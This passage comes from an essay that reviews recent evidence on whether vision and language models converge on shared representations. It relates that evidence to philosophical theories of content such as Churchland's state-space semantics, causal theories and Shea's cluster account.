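For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 falls to 0.20, while an overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no similarity above chance, so the models seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

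Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, because he wrote about relations between things. They say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but not the other way round. They found a similar pattern for video and text, at least with the larger video models.

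This is good evidence that much of the original CKA trend was an artefact, though 0.45 is still above zero. The correlation of 0.85 measures how steadily the overlap rises with capability, not how high it gets.

### Larger collections

The nearest neighbours in a small collection may not be very near. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match for a sports car might be just another vehicle, and both models might share that match because the collection contains nothing closer. Among a million, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Back into Plato's Cave* to explain why the overlap between the models' neighbours could depend on the size of the collection.

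Koepke and colleagues compared one vision model and one language model on increasingly large collections. The overlap between the models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models that had both learned from pictures, or both from text, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the large collections. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection, which is about 10 items out of 1,024 but 150,000 out of 15 million, the overlap between pictures and text hardly changed. In a collection of a million, the trend with capability disappeared for 10 neighbours but returned for the nearest 1%. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not finer distinctions.

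Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because the 10 nearest items in a larger collection lie closer to the starting point. This is right, but it doesn't really contradict Koepke and colleagues, who also say that a larger collection tests finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. When they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between language models that differed only in their random seeds hardly fell.

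Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, and found that recent ones don't continue the trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The choice of captions may partly explain this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.46 with the overlap on the Wikipedia captions, but at 0.66 with the overlap on long captions that people had written to describe pictures in detail. When another model shortened these captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so it seems to depend on how well a caption describes the picture rather than on the caption's length. Scores on mathematics problems showed no significant correlation.

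With good captions, the overlap also rose above 0.3. This was higher than for two well-known models trained on pictures and captions together, but well below the overlap of about 0.5 between models of the same kind. All these comparisons used 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so they support convergence only at the coarse level.

Better captions don't close the gap completely. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words for pictures in 1,000 categories, and found that similarity stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models were only 51% to 58% as similar as two vision models on the RSA scale, but 83% to 92% as similar on the CKA scale. CKA is higher because it mostly reflects a few broad directions on which the models agree. When they compared pictures only within a category, the RSA figure rose to between 77% and 85%, which fits less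 well with the idea that the models differ mainly in fine distinctions. But these percentages are relative to the similarity between two vision models, which may itself be lower within a category.

### Links without lengths

Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole space and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these two differences matters.

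To compare whole spaces without comparing distances, You and colleagues used minimum spanning trees, which join all the items with links of the smallest possible total length. For points at 0, 1, 3 and 10 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 10. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees, whatever their lengths. After calibration, the score still tended to rise with the models' capability. They conclude that models converge on global structure as well as on local neighbourhoods.

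They then counted each shared link or neighbour only to the extent that the two models agreed on its length. If d and d′ are the two lengths, each divided by a typical distance in its own model, the weight is

$$w = e^{-|\log d - \log d'|/\tau}$$

where τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. As τ got smaller, the scores fell and the trend flattened, both for neighbours and for trees. But the stricter settings ask a great deal. With τ = 1, a difference of 10% gives a weight of 0.91. With τ = 0.01, which You and colleagues call moderate, a difference of 1% already reduces the weight to 0.37, and one of 10% reduces it almost to zero. Separately trained networks could have quite similar distances and still fail this test.

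Shi and colleagues also doubt that the trees measure much global structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The score therefore mostly reflects how often the models agree on an item's nearest neighbour. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increases with model size.

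### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues think these studies seem to conflict because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on neighbours is near the bottom of their ordering. The tests above it require agreement on the order of all distances, then on the distances up to a scale factor, and, at the top, on the distances themselves. Huh and colleagues place the Platonic claim at the top in their idealized argument, but their evidence comes from agreement on neighbours.

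Shi and colleagues also argue that the CKA trend may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores. The threshold follows the highest chance level among all pairs of layers, which may come from a different pair than the highest score. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.30, and a large one has a CKA of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.50. Calibration turns these scores into 0.43 and 0.30, so the large model now seems less similar. Its threshold may be higher only because one of its layers has an unusually high chance level.

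They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the best layer score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster with size than the threshold did. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that it is still an open question whether models converge on global geometry.

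The evidence leaves the question of convergence open. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant result. The researchers predicted that calibrating every pair of layers before searching for the best one would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but this also reversed it. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme activations before measuring distances. The researchers found that omitting this seemingly minor step reversed the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the model, from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. The evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis may therefore be less secure than the calibration results suggest.

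### When the same outputs force the same representation

A different approach is to ask mathematically when two models must have similar representations. Suppose a model gives each possible answer y to an input x the score f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is its state and g(y) is a vector for the answer, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their scores can differ only by a constant for each input. Subtracting the score of some reference answer y₀ removes the constant:

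$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

If the answers' vectors point in enough different directions, we can solve these equations to show that f(x) equals a fixed matrix times f′(x). Results like this are called identifiability results, because the outputs identify the representation up to some transformation. Here the transformation can stretch the space, so the models match by the standard of CCA, but the distance between two inputs' representations may differ from one model to the other.

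The probabilities of real models are at best nearly equal, which guarantees much less than exact equality would. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) includes a proof in which models become increasingly certain of their answers, so the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose one network places a cat, a dog and a truck on a circle at 0°, 30° and 180°, and another places the cat at 0°, the truck at 30° and the dog at 180°. If each answer's vector is 100 times the state for its picture, both networks give every right answer a probability above 0.99999. Their outputs are almost identical, but only the first network represents the cat as more similar to the dog than to the truck.

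Training may still favour one arrangement among those that work. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks, whose units simply pass on weighted sums of their inputs. Such networks can compute the same function with infinitely many arrangements, most of which don't match. But in their setting, the usual training method, which estimates each step from a random sample of examples, leads every layer of two such networks to the same representation apart from rotation, even if the networks differ in width, depth and data. They identify at least six ways this can fail. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), which contains the underlying theorem, points out that all the solutions have the same capacity and are equally simple because they compute the same function. Huh and colleagues' appeals to capacity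 and simplicity therefore can't explain the match in this case.

Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders and got a different result with a smoother training method. The distances in each network depended on its starting weights, and no amount of data removed the differences between networks. None of 48 pairs agreed on neighbours, on distances or by CKA at any finite sample size. When the researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights, the networks agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Whether two networks converge can therefore depend on details of training unrelated to the world they represent.

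The training goal also matters. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple artificial world, two kinds of contrastive learner come to agree on the order of all distances but not on their sizes. This would explain the Aristotelian pattern, but it took about 17 billion examples for nearly all pairs to agree on the order among just eight items. In ordinary image networks with the same two training goals, all 64 pairs disagreed even about neighbours. The differences between the pretrained vision and language models also went beyond a stretching of distances that keeps their order, so this theorem probably doesn't explain them.

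### Structure in the data

Another explanation starts from what the models have in common, which is the things they represent. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a model represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes:

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M\big) + \eta$$

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the object X has, and it is the same for every model. The other terms depend on the model. M contains the weight of each attribute, the columns of A are the directions, and η is noise. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

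Suppose two models each represent "furry" and "alive" as directions at right angles, and that cats and dogs have both features while trucks have neither. In a model that gives both features a weight of 1, the inner product of cat and dog is 2, and that of cat and truck is 0. In a model that gives "furry" a weight of 2 instead, the inner products are 5 and 0. The cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in both models, but the distances differ. Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this result and use it to explain why strong models could share neighbourhoods without sharing a global geometry.

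Some evidence supports the proposal. Features from sparse autoencoders often matched better between vision and language models than the original activations. Common words also matched better between language models and text-embedding models than rare words, as expected if more data reduces the noise. But other explanations could also predict that representations match best for whatever appears most often in the training data.

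If Bangachev and colleagues are right, their account partly supports Fodor and Lepore's argument that similarity of content depends on shared semantic dimensions. It traces the similarity to attributes that are the same for every model. Networks would need to share many of these attributes, even if they had no units in common.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, give a related explanation of why networks represent translations similarly. They created artificial languages that shared abstract rules for building sentences but had different words and lower-level rules. Networks trained separately on two such languages represented translated sentences most similarly in their middle layers, where, on this account, the shared abstract structure is. The similarity was greater when the languages shared more rules. Doshi and colleagues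 distinguish this similarity of neighbourhoods from a stronger agreement within one bilingual model, in which both languages use the same directions, so a probe trained on one also works on the other. This stronger agreement appeared only when the training data included enough sentences that mixed the languages.

Shared structure in the world may not be enough to make models converge if they receive it in very different forms. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in simple simulated environments. The networks had the same design but received their input from different vision models. Those that used vision transformers mostly became more similar to a reference network during training, while the one that used an older convolutional model did not. The network with the convolutional model also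 did worst at planning in nearly every environment, so this may be a weak model failing to converge, which the hypothesis allows.

### The version that state-space semantics needs

The evidence best supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Vision and language models share broad neighbourhoods far more than expected by chance, and this overlap tends to increase with some kinds of capability when the captions are informative. There is no good evidence that they agree on fine distinctions, and it remains open whether they are converging on the same distances. Models trained on the same kind of data are much more alike, even when the test requires fine distinctions.

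Churchland's 1998 theory requires more than shared neighbourhoods. It says that a state's content depends on its distances from other states, so two networks with the same contents must agree on those distances, at least apart from scale. This requirement is close to the top of Shi and colleagues' ordering. Suppose one network places four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the third item is ten times as far from the first as the second is in one network, and three times as far in the other. On Churchland's theory, the two networks' contents are therefore at best similar.

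He doesn't need pictures and text to match. Joan and John both see and hear, so the better comparison is between models of the same kind, where the results are more favourable to him. Koepke and colleagues found an RSA score of about 0.82 between vision models from different families, and scores of 0.94 to 0.98 between language models for items within a category. On his theory, these scores support similarity of content, though not identity. We would still need to compare them with the scores of untrained models to know how much of the similarity was learned.

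Churchland could instead weaken the theory so that content depends only on which states are neighbours. Two networks could then have exactly the same contents without matching distances, and the Aristotelian evidence would be directly relevant. But a state's neighbours depend on which other items we include, and Koepke and colleagues showed that agreement can disappear quickly when we include more. A holist of this kind would have to say how large and varied the collection of items should be. Neither version answers the objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that statistical similarity alone can't settle which of several things a state represents.

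## What besides geometry might fix what a network state represents

Even if two networks arranged their states in exactly the same way, we couldn't infer that the states had the same contents. The sonar network and the birdwatcher's network have the same weights and the same geometry, but one sorts echoes and the other sorts songs. Philosophers disagree about what determines a state's content. Some say it depends on what the network's whole space resembles, and others say it depends on what causes the state or on what the state does. These views give different answers about which networks share contents.

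### One structure, two subjects

The best-known case of this kind is Twin Earth, which Hilary Putnam described in 1975. Twin Earth is identical to Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have been in exactly the same internal states, apart from the water in their bodies. Putnam argued that the first person's word "water" still referred to H₂O and the second's to XYZ. Other philosophers extended the argument from words to thoughts. It also applies to networks, because training on photographs of H₂O lakes and on identical photographs of XYZ lakes would produce the same weights.

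One response is that the twins share a narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker, and differ only in what that content picks out. The shared content might be something like "the clear liquid that we drink". But even this includes the ideas of liquid and drinking, which geometry alone doesn't supply.

Suppose four states lie along a line in activation space, at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Apart from scale, the distances between them match the distances between four towns at 0, 10, 30 and 70 kilometres along a road, and the intervals between four earthquakes in 1900, 1901, 1903 and 1907. The distances are therefore no reason to say that the states represent the towns rather than the earthquakes. Symmetry doesn't cause this problem, because all six distances are different and each state has exactly one counterpart in each domain.

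Likeness doesn't fix what a picture represents either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both sisters, so likeness can't be what makes it a photograph of Judy. Likeness also runs in both directions, while representation usually doesn't. Judy, for example, looks like her photograph but doesn't represent it.

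### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or relations are. Newman replied that any collection of things has any given structure under some relation, provided the collection has enough members.

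To see why, take a spoon, the Moon, Belgium and a Mozart sonata, and pair them in that order with the four states on the line. If π(x) is the state paired with x, and D is the distance between states, we can define a new "distance" between the things themselves:

$$D^*(x,y) = D(\pi(x),\pi(y))$$

The spoon is now 1 from the Moon, and the Moon is 6 from the sonata. The four things have exactly the same structure as the four states, and any of the other 23 pairings would work as well. So if we say only that the states share a structure with something in the world, we say little more than that the world contains at least four things.

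The natural reply is to count only real relations, such as distance in kilometres or time in years. The towns then match the states, but the collection with the spoon doesn't. This makes resemblance informative again, because whether four towns really have those distances is a matter of fact. But the choice of which relations count isn't itself part of the structure. Restricting the relations also doesn't settle whether the states represent the towns or the earthquakes, since both match under a real relation.

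### Resemblance between a map and its domain

In 1998 Churchland made content depend partly on causes, but *Neurosemantics*, a chapter of *Neurophilosophy at Work* (Churchland, 2007), removed causes from his account of when two networks share a meaning. Evan Tiffany had objected that Churchland was already using causes to decide which points in the two networks to pair. So Churchland removed the names from the four face families and described how to pair the points by shape alone, treating them as the corners of a solid in each network. We lay the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other, then rotate one solid around it until the corners meet. If they don't, we also try reversing the edge and using the mirror image. Corners that coincide have the same meaning, and corners that only come close have similar meanings. He thought symmetrical solids would be very rare in trained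 networks, although later searches have had trouble even with near-symmetries.

This explains when two portrayals are the same, but not what they portray. To explain the latter, Churchland uses the example of a car's satellite navigation. The stored street map is a map because its internal structure preserves the relations among the city's streets. The satellite link only marks the car's position on the map. Magnetic beacons in the road could do that instead, and the map would still be a map without any such link. *Plato's Camera* (2012) develops this view under the name "domain-portrayal semantics". The map as a whole portrays a domain, and each point gets its content from its place in the map.

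On this view, networks of any size have the same concepts if their maps have the same shape. By this standard, Putnam's twins have the same concepts, and so do the sonar and birdsong networks, although those two networks apply their maps to different domains. Churchland accepts that this is roughly a theory of narrow content. He thinks that sense, the way a concept portrays something, is more basic than reference, the thing it picks out.

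He also uses the navigation example against causal theories. The same satellite link could drive a street map in a car, a map of peaks and broadcast towers in a helicopter, or a map of sewers in a maintenance vehicle. Since the link is the same and the maps differ, he concludes that causes can't determine what a map means. But this argument covers only the causes of the position marker. The maps have different causes, because someone surveyed the streets for one and the sewers for another. A causal theorist can say that the maps represent different things because of these surveys.

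A larger problem is explaining how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a surveyor maps the four towns on the road but places the third at 40 kilometres instead of 30. Another road may have towns at exactly 0, 10, 40 and 70 kilometres. If a map is about whatever it fits best, this one is about the second road, which the surveyor never saw, and it contains no mistake. To call it a bad map of the first road, we need something other than fit to determine which road it is about.

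Even when we know which domain a state space represents, matching the two can be complicated. Isaac (2008), in *Prospects for Naturalizing Color*, points out that context affects colour vision, which makes it harder to treat colour space as a map of objective colours. The same grey paper looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, so one surface can correspond to several points in colour space.

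Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie have a related theory, which Townsend applies to trained networks. They distinguish first-order resemblance, in which two things share a property such as colour, from second-order resemblance, in which the relations among one set of things mirror the relations among another. On a weather map, for instance, closely spaced lines stand for a steep change in air pressure, although the air pressure doesn't change across the map. Their basic definition of second-order resemblance requires only that some objects and some relations in one system correspond to some in the other. This is weak enough for Newman's objection to apply, unless we restrict which relations count.

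Their theory uses the network's task to determine the domain, such as echoes for the sonar network, and compares the hidden states with relevant aspects of it. Two networks with different numbers of units share contents to the extent that their hidden states resemble the same domain. Townsend thinks this explains colour networks better than theories based only on clusters, because the arrangement of the hues matches human judgements. The face networks are a less clear case, because even the arrangement that the large ones shared may reflect artificial properties of the photographs instead of how alike people find the faces. If so, the theory implies that the networks represent these properties, even though their task was to recognise people.

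### Causes and the disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory says that a state means "dog" because dogs cause it. Two networks then share this content if dogs cause a state in each, however many units they have and wherever the states lie in their state spaces. The contents can be strictly identical even if the networks have nothing else in common, which suits an atomist like Fodor. The theory also gives the expected results for Twin Earth and the birdwatcher, because the causes differ.

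But dogs are never the only cause of the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists a fox in poor light, a dose of LSD, an electrode, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" If every cause counts, the state means "dog or fox or LSD or..." and can never be wrong. Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem. A causal theory has to say which causes determine the content and which produce errors, without assuming what the state means.

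We might try choosing the cause with the strongest statistical link. Townsend describes a method of this kind by the philosopher Feraz Azhar, which divides the hidden layer's activation space into regions that lead to the same output. Each region represents the class of inputs x that makes the largest contribution to the information it carries:

$$i(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

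Here P(x,y) is the probability that an input belongs to class x and its state falls in region y. Suppose we show a network five dogs and five foxes, and only the states for the five dogs and one dimly lit fox fall in region y. The score for "dog" is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3), or 0.37, and the score for "fox" is −0.16. The region therefore means "dog", and the fox in it is an error, as we would want.

However, this result depends on which classes we consider. The class "dog or dimly lit fox" scores 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.36), or 0.44, which is higher than the score for "dog". If the state represents that class, the network made no mistake. Azhar's method avoids such classes because the person who trains the network chooses the classes in advance, but this means that the statistics alone don't determine the content.

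Another approach says that a state represents only what causes it under normal conditions. This excludes LSD and perhaps foxes in poor light, but not the intermediate steps between a dog and the state it causes. Whenever someone sees a dog in good light, the dog's image on the retina also causes the state, so we would still need a reason to say that the state represents the dog and not the image.

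Fodor's own solution is that the state represents dogs if foxes cause it only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if foxes didn't. Shea thinks many trained networks meet this condition but that it doesn't explain much. If an output depends on dogs in this way, it is because someone trained it to respond to dogs, so the trainer's intentions determine what it represents.

These problems make it harder to answer Fodor and Lepore's question to Churchland. They had asked why, if causes can determine what the basic axes mean, causes shouldn't determine every other content too. Churchland replied in 2007 that no law of nature connects socks, as such, to anything in a child's brain. The child must learn to tell socks from shoes, mittens, tea cosies and hand puppets, using many cues that are unreliable on their own. So only someone who already knows a lot can have a state that socks reliably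 cause.

Churchland is right about learning, but Fodor can accept the point. Astronomers need lenses to detect a distant planet, but their thoughts about the planet aren't partly about lenses. Similarly, a network might need a richly structured space to detect socks without that structure being part of what its sock state means. Churchland shows that causal theorists need an account of the network's internal structure to explain how the causal link is possible, but not that the structure determines the content.

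### Clusters that help a network succeed

Shea's theory starts from the fact that trained networks often classify new inputs correctly. New inputs often produce hidden states in the same clusters as the training examples. Shea explains the network's success by saying that each cluster tracks a property that the new and old inputs share, and that this property matters for the task. On his account, a cluster represents the property that meets three conditions:

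- All the inputs that produce states in the cluster have it.
- It distinguishes them from the inputs of the layer's other clusters.
- It is causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent.

To find the clusters, he uses only training examples that the network classifies correctly.

The property need not be in the training labels. Shea mentions a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned to answer questions about family relationships and became sensitive to people's age and nationality. Another, by Jeffrey Elman, learned to predict the next word from arbitrary codes for words. Its hidden states separated nouns from verbs and, among the nouns, living things from non-living things.

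This theory allows for mistakes. If a new fox produces a state in the dog cluster, the network misrepresents the fox, because the cluster still represents a dog. The theory also excludes some odd disjunctions. All red samples are "red or blue or green or yellow", but Shea argues that such a property plays no part in causal laws. He admits that he doesn't explain the distinction he relies on between natural and artificial properties. Resemblance theories need a similar distinction to answer Newman.

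The requirement that a property be relevant to the task also matters for networks that take shortcuts. Shea retells the unpublished story of a network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect the light, because all the tank photographs were taken in the morning. It failed on new pictures. Dujmović and colleagues' pixel network succeeded on new photographs if they had the right dot, but the dot is irrelevant to whether something is a dog. Neither network meets Shea's conditions for representing the property its trainers wanted it to detect.

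Two differently built networks therefore share a content if each has a cluster that tracks the same property in the right way. The clusters don't need to be arranged the same way in both networks, and the networks can share some contents without sharing all of them.

Some holism remains, because a cluster's content has to distinguish it from the others in its layer. In a network that sorts only dogs from trucks, "dog", "animal" and "alive" all fit the dog cluster. If we retrain the network to put cats in a cluster of their own, "animal" and "alive" no longer distinguish the dogs. The dog cluster's content may then have changed or become more definite, even if its points haven't moved. But a cluster's content depends on the other clusters much less than it does in Churchland's theory.

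The main objection to Shea's theory is that it derives the hidden contents from the contents of the outputs, which come from the person who trained the network. Shea accepts this for artificial networks and suggests that in animals, evolution or learning could supply the purposes instead. Contents would then depend on history, which raises a puzzle from Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates Swampman, who has no past but is an exact duplicate of a living person. If contents depend on history, Swampman's states have no contents, although they work just like the person's. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea answered in 2018 that Swampman's states have no settled contents at first, but acquire them as he interacts with the world and learns from success and failure. A network that got its weights by chance would presumably be in the same position.

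### Accounts that combine structure with use and history

If structure alone doesn't settle what a state represents and causes alone leave too many candidates, a theory could use both. Dan Ryder's dissertation *Neurosemantics* (2002, unrelated to Churchland's chapter of that name) treats the cortex as a model-building machine that interacts with the environment and produces internal structures matching structures outside. What a model represents depends on the principles the machine works by and the history of that interaction. On this view, the sonar network and the birdwatcher's network represent different things because they learned from different things, but two machines with different parts could still model the same thing.

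Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, add a requirement about how a system uses its states. They begin with two classifications, each of which sorts individual items, called tokens, into types. Suppose the tokens on one side are pictures, with types such as "dog" and "truck", and the tokens on the other side are hidden states, with regions of activation space as their types. One function, f↑, takes each type of picture to a region, and another, f↓, takes each hidden state b back to a picture. The classifications match perfectly if, for every state b and every type a,

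$$f^{\downarrow}(b)\ \text{is of type}\ a \iff b\ \text{is of type}\ f^{\uparrow}(a)$$

If f↓ takes each state to the picture that produced it, this rule means that a picture is of a dog exactly when its state falls in the dog region. A fox picture whose state falls in that region breaks the rule for one state. Mamak and Miłkowski allow for such exceptions with a looser relation, infocorrespondence, which requires the rule to hold only for some tokens and types. One state can also belong to several classifications at once, for example by shape in one part of the brain and by motion in another. They call their theory the Correspondence Network Framework because it concerns many such relations operating together.

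Mamak and Miłkowski don't think correspondence is enough for representation. They think the system must also use the information to guide what it does, and must be able to detect errors by comparing different sources. Philosophers have long argued about whether a frog's visual cells represent flies, since the frog also snaps at small dark dummies. Mamak and Miłkowski suggest that the cells may not represent anything, because frogs don't seem to notice any inconsistency when they swallow a dummy.

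By this standard, two differently built networks could share contents if they had corresponding states and each used them in this way. But the finished sonar network would probably have no contents to share, because it has no second source of information and no way to notice a mistake. The computer compared each output with the correct answer only during training. The standard therefore seems too strict for explaining how such a network classifies new echoes, which is what Shea's theory was designed to do. The looser correspondence also needs to hold only in part, so it is very easy to satisfy, as Newman would have predicted. Content is therefore determined mostly by the causal channels and the checks for error.

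Mamak and Miłkowski think representational similarity analysis provides evidence about content, since it shows that human and monkey brains both separate living from non-living things and group faces together. But the analysis doesn't show whether anything later in the system uses these groupings or checks them for errors. They advise researchers who suspect that a state is a representation to look for the mechanisms that evaluate it.

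### What modern models represent

In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren use these debates to criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They object to inferring from similar encodings that models represent the structure of one reality, but not to engineers calling any useful internal encoding a representation. Similarity measures show that two models organise their inputs alike, but don't show why a state represents one thing and not another, or when it represents something wrongly. The evidence is therefore compatible with the weaker conclusion that large models develop similar useful structures.

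This is a fair criticism of the strongest form of the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' claim about a shared statistical model assumes less, because two models can give the same estimates of how often things occur together even if philosophers can't say what the models' states represent.

Landau and Keren also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' results show the disjunction problem causing trouble in practice, since larger models have more opportunities for accidental similarity. But accidental similarity is a different problem from the disjunction problem. Shuffling the captions, as Gröger and colleagues did, can identify accidental matches but can't determine whether a state represents dogs or images of dogs. Dogs and images of dogs occur together in the data, so shuffling separates the state from both at once.

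Their own proposal follows Shea. Training can give a large language model's states functions, even though the model didn't evolve. Researchers should therefore find out which states contribute to success and failure on particular tasks, and how later parts of the model use them. On this view, interpretability work that traces causes inside a model gives better evidence about content than comparing two geometries. It might also show that content depends on the task, in which case there is no single answer to whether two general-purpose models represent a sentence the same way.

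Language models trained only on text raise a further problem, because only text has ever caused their states directly. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such models can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages. It can imitate small talk, but it can't help when one islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

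Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied with an argument that also goes back to Putnam. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they belong to a community that uses it that way. Language models are trained on text from the same community, so their words might refer for the same reason. But this argument is about the words a model produces, which can get their reference from other speakers even if no state inside the model represents elms.

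In work on what they call the vector grounding problem, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a network's internal vector can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. Predicting the next word mostly rewards a model for accuracy about text. Later training on human judgements can also reward accuracy about the world, for instance when people prefer true answers. On this account, two models with the same geometry could differ in what their vectors refer to because only one had this further training. That training is unlikely to leave the geometry exactly the same, but a small change in geometry could go with a large change in content.

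### Models that learned from one world

Defenders of convergence can reply that real models learn from photographs and text about the same world, so they share causes as well as structure. Shea makes a narrower version of this point about networks trained in the same environment. If two networks give the same outputs for the same samples and group those samples into the same clusters, he sees no basis for giving the clusters different contents.

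This is a good reply to examples like Twin Earth and the birdwatcher. We know that two vision models both learned from pictures of dogs, so we don't have to consider whether one of them represents birdsong. But then geometry is evidence of shared content only because we already know something about the causes. Even learning from the same pictures may not be enough, as the pixel network showed.

The reply is less secure for a vision model and a language model. A dog reflects light into a camera, which produces the pixels that the vision model receives. A dog also leads someone to write "dog", which produces the tokens that the language model receives. The two causal chains share the dog but not the later steps. The models can share a content if their states represent the dog, but not if they represent patterns of pixels and patterns of words. Causal theories have no agreed way of choosing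 which step a state represents, so a shared world doesn't settle whether the models share contents.

Experiments can narrow the choice by changing one step and keeping another the same. We could photograph the dog from behind, or rewrite its caption without the word "dog", and see whether each model's state stays the same and still has the same effects. A state that stays the same through many such changes is a better candidate for representing dogs than one that changes with the fur texture or the word. These experiments can't distinguish Judy from Trudy, or one kind of water from the other, because both candidates produce the same input. In those cases, we would have to know which one the network had learned from.
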